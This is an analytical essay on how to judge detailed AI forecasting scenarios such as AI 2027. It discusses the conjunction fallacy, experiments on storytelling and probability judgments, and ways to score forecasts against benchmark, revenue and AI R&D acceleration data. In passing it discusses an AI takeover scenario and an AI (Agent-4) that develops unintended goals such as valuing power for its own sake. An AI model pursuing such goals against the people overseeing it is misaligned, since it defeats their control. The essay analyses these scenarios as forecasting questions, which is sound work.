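*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that people who argue for disaster can make the opposite mistake. They list alternative routes to disaster, any of which would be enough, rather than steps that must all happen. If someone lists ten independent routes and gives each a modest-sounding 20%, the chance of at least one is 89%. In both cases, a moderate probability for each item feels safe, but the length of the list mostly determines the result.

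### The part of the objection that survives

The objection limits how much anyone should believe the dated story, but it doesn't show that an AI takeover, or even an early one, is nearly impossible. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo and Lifland both gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. They had to give the racing ending, on its published schedule, a lower chance still, because it also requires the AI to be misaligned and the committee to vote for racing. A reader who finishes the story thinking that all this will probably happen on time is more confident than Kokotajlo and Lifland were.

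Yudkowsky's warning about packages also still applies, because some parts of AI 2027 have much better support than others. A reader who checks the forecast of computing power and finds it careful has not learned anything about what goals an AI will have.

For the AI's goals, readers can compare the chance of one specific version with the chance of a broader class. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, the supplement on this question, sets out six types of goal that Agent-3 might develop, from the ones in its written instructions to ones nobody intended. One type covers goals that merely went along with success in training, including goals such as knowledge and power that are useful for almost any purpose. Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave a 50% chance that this type would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour, and Larsen gave 80%. (An AI can have several types of goal at once, so each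 author's figures add up to far more than 100%.)

Lifland's 10–20% was for the narrower version in the story, in which the AI values these useful things for their own sake. The two figures are for slightly different questions, but the gap between them is roughly what we would expect from the conjunction rule. Readers who find Agent-4's particular goals implausible mostly agree with Lifland, but they still have to estimate how likely an AI is to have some other goal that conflicts with ours. The story's vivid description of Agent-4's goals doesn't help with that estimate, so readers who found the goals convincing because of it have to make the estimate too.

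## Experiments on whether stories make events seem likelier

Added details can't make a story more probable, but readers may react as though they did. Psychologists have been testing this since the 1970s and have good evidence that people often judge an event more likely when a short description includes a cause for it. There is much less evidence about long stories, and nobody appears to have published an experiment on readers of AI 2027.

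### A bank teller and a diplomatic crisis

The best-known experiment is about an invented woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students that Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

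Tversky and Kahneman think people answer by resemblance. Linda doesn't sound much like a bank teller, but she sounds like a feminist, so "feminist bank teller" seems to fit her better than "bank teller" alone. When another group could choose which statement to bet on for an imagined $10 prize, 56% still picked the feminist bank teller. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the same mistake.

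Events in a dated AI story cause one another, and Tversky and Kahneman tested a problem with a similar link between its facts. They asked 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. Was it more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55? The second was wrongly chosen by 58%. In another version, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., whose age could not help to explain Mr F.'s heart attack, and the share who made the error fell to 29%. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the link between the two facts rather than from the extra detail.

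Professional forecasters also made this kind of error. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The table gives the average answers (geometric means) to this question and two similar ones.

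| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

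Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people who see a cause and its effect naturally think about how likely the effect would be if the cause happened. An invasion of Poland could easily have led to a diplomatic break. That high conditional probability then raises people's estimate that both events will happen, even though the invasion itself was unlikely. A reader of AI 2027 could make the same mistake by noticing how naturally each event follows from the last and forgetting to consider how likely the first one was.

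These results don't show how much a story would change someone's forecast for AI. The forecasters' estimate more than tripled, but it rose by only a third of a percentage point. If an added cause raised a 10% forecast by the same third of a point, the change would hardly matter. If it multiplied the odds by the same factor as in Istanbul, the forecast would rise to about 27%, or to about 14% with the factor from the flood question. Tversky and Kahneman also chose their problems to bring out the error, so they warn against using their results to estimate how common the error is.

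### The dispute over wording

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many people who gave the "wrong" answer about Linda were making a sensible guess about what the question meant. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean something like "plausible", and people usually assume that a speaker mentions details for a reason. Someone who has just heard about Linda's politics might reasonably think the question is about which description suits her.

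Both sides accept that asking for counts usually reduces the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the second. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% did so. The share fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought counting makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought it removes the ambiguity in "probable".

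In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman published joint experiments, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Participants still made the error in some versions that asked for counts, and the two sides continued to disagree about why. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a review of an earlier exchange, a blogger sympathises with Gigerenzer's research programme but much less with his wish to discredit the original findings.

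The dispute matters less for the forecasters in Istanbul. Each of them saw only one version of the question, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion, as Yudkowsky points out in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*. They also gave numerical estimates, which makes it less likely that they read "probable" as "plausible".

Readers of a dated story are in a similar position, because they see only the detailed version of the forecast. An author could help by asking them in how many of 100 possible futures AI automates coding by the end of 2027, and in how many of those China also steals the leading model. Readers would find it hard to give a bigger number for the second question than for the first.

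### Imagining an outcome

The forecasters in Istanbul only had to read a sentence. Other researchers have asked people to spend time imagining an outcome, which is closer to what people do when they read a story.

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Another 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions for its overall record did not differ. Asking some students to explain the outcome they had imagined made no further difference. Carroll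 concluded that events seem likelier when they come to mind easily.

Imagining an event can affect what people do as well as what they predict. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested, came to think that event was more likely to happen to them. They also asked some homeowners to imagine enjoying cable television and gave others an ordinary description of it. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 20% of the second.

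In a 1991 review of this research, Derek Koehler argued that when people explain or imagine an outcome, they temporarily treat it as true and interpret the evidence in that light, which makes them more confident in it. Thinking about an alternative can reduce the effect. Stories with more than one ending may therefore inflate readers' confidence less, but only about the parts that differ. Someone who reads both endings of AI 2027 has still imagined only one date for the automation of coding.

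Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book about two decades of political forecasts, describes experiments in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, a common exercise in business and government. The experts raised their probabilities for so many outcomes that the totals for mutually exclusive ones added up to well over 100%. Those most willing to consider different points of view, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities the most.

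This is the best evidence that scenarios can cause errors. If someone's estimate rises after they read one story, the new figure might be better than the old one. But if the same person gives a 60% chance that Quebec will leave Canada and a 70% chance that it will stay (invented figures), the two add up to more than 100%, so at least one must be too high, whatever Quebec does.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students that an invented disease was spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Trying to imagine the hard symptoms made the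 disease seem less likely.

A single AI story could have both effects if Sherman and colleagues' result applies. Most office workers can picture software that does a colleague's job, but few can picture 300,000 copies of an AI doing a year's research every week. The early part of AI 2027 might therefore make automated coding seem likelier, while the later part makes superintelligence seem less likely.

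### What researchers know about AI stories

The large audience for AI 2027 doesn't show what people concluded from it. 80,000 Hours chose the story for its first long video partly because it thought a video arguing that AI is dangerous might depend more than a story on viewers already trusting the makers. 80,000 Hours reported that the video had passed 10 million views by March 2026. By the end of 2025, people had watched about 29% of it on average, and the makers had no good data on whether it changed what anyone did.

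The closest thing to a trial of an AI story against an argument is Field's (2025) survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* It randomly assigned AI researchers and engineers one of four short readings: a vivid near-future scenario from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner; an argument about AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell; an older essay about dangerous technologies; or a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. Before and after reading, they rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

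None of the readings had a statistically significant effect, and the scenario did no better than the magazine article. But only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for a few minutes of reading. Asking the same people before and after makes smaller differences somewhat easier to detect. The survey is therefore evidence against a dramatic effect on experts, but provides little evidence about a modest one. Field also asked about agreement rather than probabilities, and experts may be the hardest audience to persuade.

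Two much larger experiments tested stories about other risks. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built software that helps people write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants spent six or seven minutes writing with the software, some read a ready-made story on the same subject, and some used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers then measured how close the risk felt to participants, for example how clearly they could imagine its effects on them, and how strongly they supported policies to deal with it.

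The table compares both kinds of story with the unrelated writing, in standard deviations. The figures for the ready-made stories come from subtracting the paper's published differences.

| | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, personalised story | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Closeness, ready-made story | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Policy support, personalised story | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |
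| Policy support, ready-made story | −0.06 | 0.13 |

The ready-made satellite story is the most like a dated AI story of any material in these experiments, since it was a NATO workshop's scenario of a hypothetical attack. It made the risk feel a good deal closer but hardly changed which policies people supported. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't ask anyone how likely the events were, and a danger can feel close without seeming probable.

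Participants in these experiments also noticed implausible details. The story in the science funding experiment included a 14-month wait for a medical appointment. The wait was the second most common theme both in comments about what worked and in comments about what didn't, because it helped some people picture the consequences and gave others something specific to disbelieve. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the substantive complaints were about plausibility, although the personalised stories changed attitudes more. Some readers clearly do notice that each added detail makes a story less likely, which the objection to detailed stories assumes they overlook. Marcus, for example, counted eight unlikely conditions in AI 2027.

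Arguments can also raise people's estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares summarised the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and then answered objections and questions. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and this was a move of only one range. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer.

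The 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The event had no comparison group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that storytelling is the cause when readers of AI 2027 become more worried, because an hour of argument and discussion may have a similar effect.

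The event also shows why a survey of AI 2027's readers wouldn't settle the question. The audience's median was already 50% before Soares spoke, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People who choose to attend a talk about extinction, or to read a long story about it, probably already differ from everyone else.

Making an event seem likely is also different from getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. Someone can think extinction is quite likely and still be more motivated by a message about their children's future.

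### What carries over to a story like AI 2027

The main reason to expect the laboratory results to apply to AI 2027 is that it explains why each event leads to the next. In Istanbul, one such explanation was enough to raise professional forecasters' estimates. A disclaimer may not cancel the effect, since the tax-return scenarios in Newby-Clark and colleagues' experiment influenced even readers who knew the scenarios were slanted.

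The size of the effect is much harder to carry over to stories like AI 2027. Most of these experiments used a sentence or a few minutes of imagining, and the researchers usually asked for predictions immediately afterwards. Someone who spends hours on AI 2027 and its supplements has more time to become absorbed in the story, but also more time to find mistakes and read criticism, and may have forgotten most of the details a month later. Multiplying the Istanbul effect by the number of events in the story would be a mistake.

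Unlike the sentence about Poland, AI 2027 also contains evidence. It describes how fast AI systems have been improving, how much computing power companies expect to have, and how AI might speed up its own development. Readers who didn't know this should probably change their forecasts, and a plain report with the same facts would give them the same reason to.

A rise in belief is therefore not an error in itself. Even in Istanbul, where the two averages can't both have been right, we can't tell from them alone which was wrong. Reading about the invasion may have led one group to estimate too high, or the other group may have estimated too low because they hadn't thought of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to judge its probability.

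People sometimes underestimate AI. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. A vivid story published in 2021 about an AI winning a gold medal in 2025 would have made many readers' forecasts more accurate, even if every detail about the company and the model had been wrong.

### An experiment that would settle it

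To find out whether the story form misleads people, researchers would have to separate its effect from that of the evidence in the story. They could randomly assign people to read one of five texts: AI 2027, a plain report with the same evidence and forecasts, an equally vivid story in which AI progress stalls, a plain report making the case for a stall, or something unrelated. Everyone would estimate the chances of AGI by 2030, an AI takeover, and a few specific events from the stories, both right after reading and a month later.

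If AI 2027 raised estimates no more than the plain report did, the rise would be due to the evidence. If each story moved estimates further than its matching report did, one up and the other down, the story form would be adding confidence that didn't come from the evidence. Researchers could also ask about things that will be known within a year, such as scores on AI benchmarks, to find out whether reading the stories made people better or worse forecasters.

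The experiment would have to be much bigger than Field's. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups with 80% probability would take about 400 people per group, or 2,000 across five groups. The researchers would also have to choose the answer format carefully. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. If AI 2027 changed people's answers in only one of these formats, that would be weak evidence that it had changed their beliefs.

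## Judging a story against what happened

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both gave better than even odds that nobody would have built AGI by 1 January 2028. That outcome therefore can't refute them by itself, though many people will say it shows that AI 2027 was wrong. The outcome could still change how much we trust them relative to forecasters who expected something else, by an amount that depends on what each forecaster claimed.

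### What would count against each kind of claim

One late event can't refute a median, but readers can test many medians together. If a forecaster publishes 20 medians for unrelated events and 17 of the events come late, something is wrong with the forecasts, since a fair coin lands heads at least 17 times in 20 only about 0.1% of the time. Dates for AI milestones suit this test poorly because they mostly depend on the same few unknowns, so 17 milestones could all be late for one reason.

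A forecaster should expect the modal year to be wrong unless it has more than half of the probability. Someone who gives each modal year a 25% chance should be wrong about three times in four, and being right much more often would mean that 25% was too low. Readers need the percentage to know how many misses to expect.

Critics can hardly test an illustrative story against events, so they have to examine its mechanism. They can test a branch of a story only if the branch's condition comes true.

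### How much an uneventful 2027 would show

Suppose an author gave a 24% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gave 2%. We can compare their forecasts by dividing the probability one gave to the actual result by the probability the other gave it.

| Result at the end of 2027 | Author's probability | Sceptic's probability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superhuman coder | 76% | 98% | Favours the sceptic by 0.98/0.76, or about 1.3 |
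| Superhuman coder | 24% | 2% | Favours the author by 0.24/0.02, or 12 |

A reader who starts out trusting the author and the sceptic equally should be only 56% confident in the sceptic if no superhuman coder appears, but 92% confident in the author if one does. It would take about ten independent results of the first kind to outweigh one of the second.

This is fair to both, because the sceptic took the bigger risk by giving a probability of only 2%. But even if the author's 24% is right, there is a 76% chance that the result will favour the sceptic. An uneventful 2027 will probably seem like much stronger evidence against the author than it is.

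Forecasters sometimes judge a forecast instead by how close its date was to the actual one. FutureSearch, whose April 2025 forecast was the latest of the three in the timelines supplement, concedes that if AI takes off in 2029 or 2032, the other forecasters will on net have been closer. This method rewards a good central estimate but ignores how confident each forecaster was. It also suits medians better than modes, because a mode isn't meant to mark the middle of a forecast.

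### What readers can score before the ending

The AI Futures Project wanted its concrete predictions to let people "evaluate years later who was right". Some of them could be checked within months. AI 2027, for example, predicts benchmark scores for mid-2025 in its footnotes, and it also gives figures for company revenue at the end of each year.

Readers can also check the order of events. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, language models go from predicting text to chatting, then to reasoning in written notes, and then to acting as agents. Things did happen in that order. Each step builds on the one before, so few people would have guessed a different order, and the prediction was easier than the roughly 4% chance of ordering four events correctly at random (1 in 24) would suggest.

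The third thing to score is pace. If five months of events in the story take ten months in reality, progress is at 50% of the story's pace. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and in the story the leading company reaches $500 billion that June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so on this measure progress was at less than half the story's pace.

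A pace can be turned into a new date, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did in February 2026 with an overall figure of 65%. The story's takeoff runs through 2027, from 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives about 32 and 49 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and adjusting for that gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

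This calculation usefully separates a story's speed from its plot, since events could follow the same plot more slowly. But it assumes that progress stays at the same fraction of the story's pace. That is doubtful for a story about AI speeding up its own development, where a small early delay could grow or disappear.

### The 2021 story

Readers have had five years to test *What 2026 Looks Like*. Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, picked 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded each for correctness and difficulty. Spicer spent about an hour on this, relying mostly on intuition and making a few quick searches. Spicer changed several grades after showing them to Lifland, who didn't review them all carefully.

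| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(Spicer gave the last two totals as 8 and 6, but a commenter noticed that the rows don't add up to that.)

Over half of the predictions were right, though the share fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. Spicer was especially impressed by Kokotajlo's prediction that, by 2023, AI revenue would pay back training costs within about a year. The worst misses were the predictions that the hype would fade in 2024 and that new factories would end the chip shortage. Seven chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but none could make the most advanced chips.

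Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo agreed that he had been wrong about chip factories. He had also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split Americans into groups with separate internets by 2026, a prediction he thinks he "basically missed". He had expected companies to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead.

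Kokotajlo's story also made some developments too small or too late. In the story, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots in 2026, but he told Collier that the real number was already in the billions. The fight over chip exports to China began in 2022, two years earlier than in the story.

The two reviews disagree about one prediction. Kokotajlo had written that nobody would see substantially bigger models in 2024. Spicer listed this among the three most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as a miss and Kokotajlo accepted that. It depends on what "substantially" means. Other sentences are even harder to grade, such as "The hype is building", which Spicer included as a prediction for 2022. When Spicer had an AI model grade the predictions too, its correctness scores differed from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. (The model couldn't search the web.)

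When Collier asked how much this record should raise her trust in AI 2027, Kokotajlo replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that AI 2027 looks fewer years ahead but covers more technological change, and said he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years in the 2021 story. Selection also flatters the record, since people reread that story partly because it turned out well and don't reread the ones that failed. The record is good evidence that Kokotajlo can foresee several years of fairly continuous progress, but much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, which the published part of the 2021 story never reaches.

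### AI 2027 in its first sixteen months

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) is an early check that a reader made in October of that year. AI 2027 had forecast that by mid-2025 AI would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. At the end of September, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% and 82%, and a few days later another system reached 70% on OSWorld. The reader took the deadline to be August and concluded that progress was behind by "weeks, not months".

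Commenters disputed this, pointing out that only about five months had passed since publication, so being a month late meant progress was taking about 25% longer than in the story. The test results fit both a constant one-month delay, which would move the events of January 2027 to February, and a delay that grew in proportion, which would move them to June.

The scores were also less comparable than they looked. The 82% came from a setup that ran many attempts in parallel, and a commenter doubted that it should count. Lifland and Kokotajlo later used 74.5% as the best score for mid-2025, which makes the prediction's error large instead of small. The OSWorld scores were from a revised version of the test, on which one older model had scored 8 points higher than on the old version and another had scored 7 points lower.

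Another commenter thought that predictions a few months ahead were too easy, and that even a firm sceptic's error would hardly have been bigger. An AI Digest survey, which the research group Epoch AI helped to analyse, supports this. In it, 421 people forecast scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for OSWorld was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. For SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. People who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so the 2025 benchmarks couldn't show whose dates were better.

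AI 2027 graded its own 2025 predictions in February 2026 and published a spreadsheet with every quantitative prediction and result. It judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on pace. For the quantitative ones, it reported a headline figure of 65%, averaging by category first so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, wouldn't dominate. Counting all 15 equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

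OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion the story predicted. Besides the valuation and SWE-bench, the story's misses included the top company's lead, which it predicted would be three to nine months. The authors put the actual lead at no more than two months.

Two of the grades depend heavily on the starting point. METR's time horizon for coding tasks grew at 104% of the pace of a typical model run that fits the story, but only 66% of the pace of the mistaken curve on the AI 2027 website. The speed-up of AI research scored badly partly because the authors had set its early-2025 level too high. A member of the AI Futures Project explained in a comment that the speed-up had only reached that level by late 2025, and called the grade "arguably" too harsh because the speed-up had really grown during the year.

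In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate to 70–90% of the story's pace. Kokotajlo used 75%, which implied that AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027; at 60%, it would happen in early 2028. But the new estimate isn't directly comparable with the old one, because the authors had removed some expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow.

They named public attention as their biggest error. They had expected more Americans to call AI the country's most important problem, but the survey they had chosen showed no increase. The forecasters in AI Digest's survey made the same mistake. The section of the story on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was also mostly wrong. The authors had seen no sign that China had merged its AI projects, and they thought American companies' security was worse than in the story.

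Harms did well on two of these points. In his 2025 review he objected to the leading company's big lead, and he doubted that China would start a large nationalisation effort in mid-2026. The authors' figures for February and August also fitted his prediction that the story would seem too fast in hindsight. But the shortfall came from ordinary causes, such as benchmark scores and valuations rising more slowly than predicted, rather than from a shock such as a war.

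### The story's late 2026 and the real one

In the story, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the matching annualised figure at $55 billion, which is higher because it scales the most recent revenue up to a full year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow 2.75-fold in 2026 to match the story. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At those rates, either company could pass $55 billion by the end of 2026. A few months after the February grading, one of the authors commented that revenue had moved further ahead of the story and that valuations were now about on trend.

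The speed of AI research matters more to the plot. In the story, the latest version of Agent-1 doubles the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in January 2027 Agent-2 triples it. The closest real measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Their main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, which was growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The figure fell to 1.4 when models from all developers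 were included.

This "twice" and the story's "double" measure different things. The story compares OpenBrain's algorithmic progress with what its researchers would achieve at the same moment without AI. METR compares Anthropic's total progress with its own past, so its figure also includes gains from computing power and anything else that changed.

A speedup in total AI progress can be roughly converted into a speedup in algorithmic progress. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms, so doubling the speed of algorithmic work would make total progress only 1.5 times as fast. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If the total rate of progress there has doubled, AI has added 0.8 of the old rate. Adding this to the 0.5 that already came from algorithms gives 1.3, so algorithmic progress would be 2.6 times as fast as before.

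| Total progress, relative to the past | Implied speed-up of algorithmic progress from AI | Where this falls in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.5× | Early 2026 |
| 1.4× (all developers) | 1.6× | Soon after early 2026 |
| 2× | 2.6× | Between late 2026 and January 2027 |
| 3× | 4.2× | About March 2027 |

METR's central estimate therefore puts Anthropic on the story's schedule or slightly ahead of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts Anthropic several months ahead. But the range METR considers plausible covers more than a year of the story, from the first useful research assistants to the superhuman coder. The conversion also assumes AI contributed nothing to past progress, which makes the implied speed-ups somewhat too low.

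Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence is from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. But Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

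Small differences in wording have produced different headlines. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company had crossed its own early warning threshold by July. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarizes METR's finding as the company developing AI about twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks.

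Staff surveys give another measure. In April 2026 Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast at coding. Coding is only part of research, and people may misjudge their own speed. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier survey, partly because of its small sample and the way the company framed the questions. Someone grading AI 2027 could choose the 1.4 to make it look slow or the employees' 4 to support it, so a fair grade has to use the story's own measure or convert to it.

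The story's claims about jobs are too vague to grade this way. In the story, AI has taken some jobs and created others by late 2026, and the market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil", but AI 2027 gives no unemployment rate or number of jobs lost. The same passage has two precise claims, a 30% rise in the stock market over 2026 and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington. Readers can check both when the year is over, but neither would help much in predicting whether AI will automate its own research.

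### A sceptic's predictions for 2027

Sceptics can be graded too if they write their predictions down. Lunt (2025), a programmer, did so in *My AI Predictions for 2027* after imagining "sipping eggnog and gloating" at Christmas 2027 and realising that this wouldn't count without a public record. Lunt predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not be meaningfully improving itself or outperforming most coders, and that people will broadly agree that language models are reaching a plateau. Lunt also predicts that models will still reason in text, that Chinese spies won't have stolen any model's weights, and that no committee will have the power to pause AI.

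Most of this list doesn't distinguish Lunt's views from those of the people it is aimed at. One AI 2027 author replied that they agreed with most of the predictions in the median case, and another said that all of them expected timelines longer than 2027. If Lunt turns out to be right about the stolen weights and the committee, that will favor Lunt's view over theirs by a factor more like 1.3 than 12.

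The plateau is a better test, because the first author gave it less than a 50% chance. METR's findings already count against it, and against the prediction that AI won't be meaningfully improving itself. Lunt did expect AI to work longer and more reliably on simple, well-specified tasks, so some of the progress METR measured fits the list. But models seem unlikely to be near a plateau while one of the leading companies is improving them twice as fast as before.

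Lunt allows that programmers may have trouble finding work because of hype, but not because AI can do the work. A bad year for junior programmers would fit both Lunt's account and the story's, and readers couldn't tell from employment figures alone which was right.

Lunt's list also has no probabilities. One of the authors asked Lunt for the date by which a superhuman coder would be 50% likely. That date would help, but the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would help more, because readers could then work out in January 2028 how much the result counted for or against Lunt's list.
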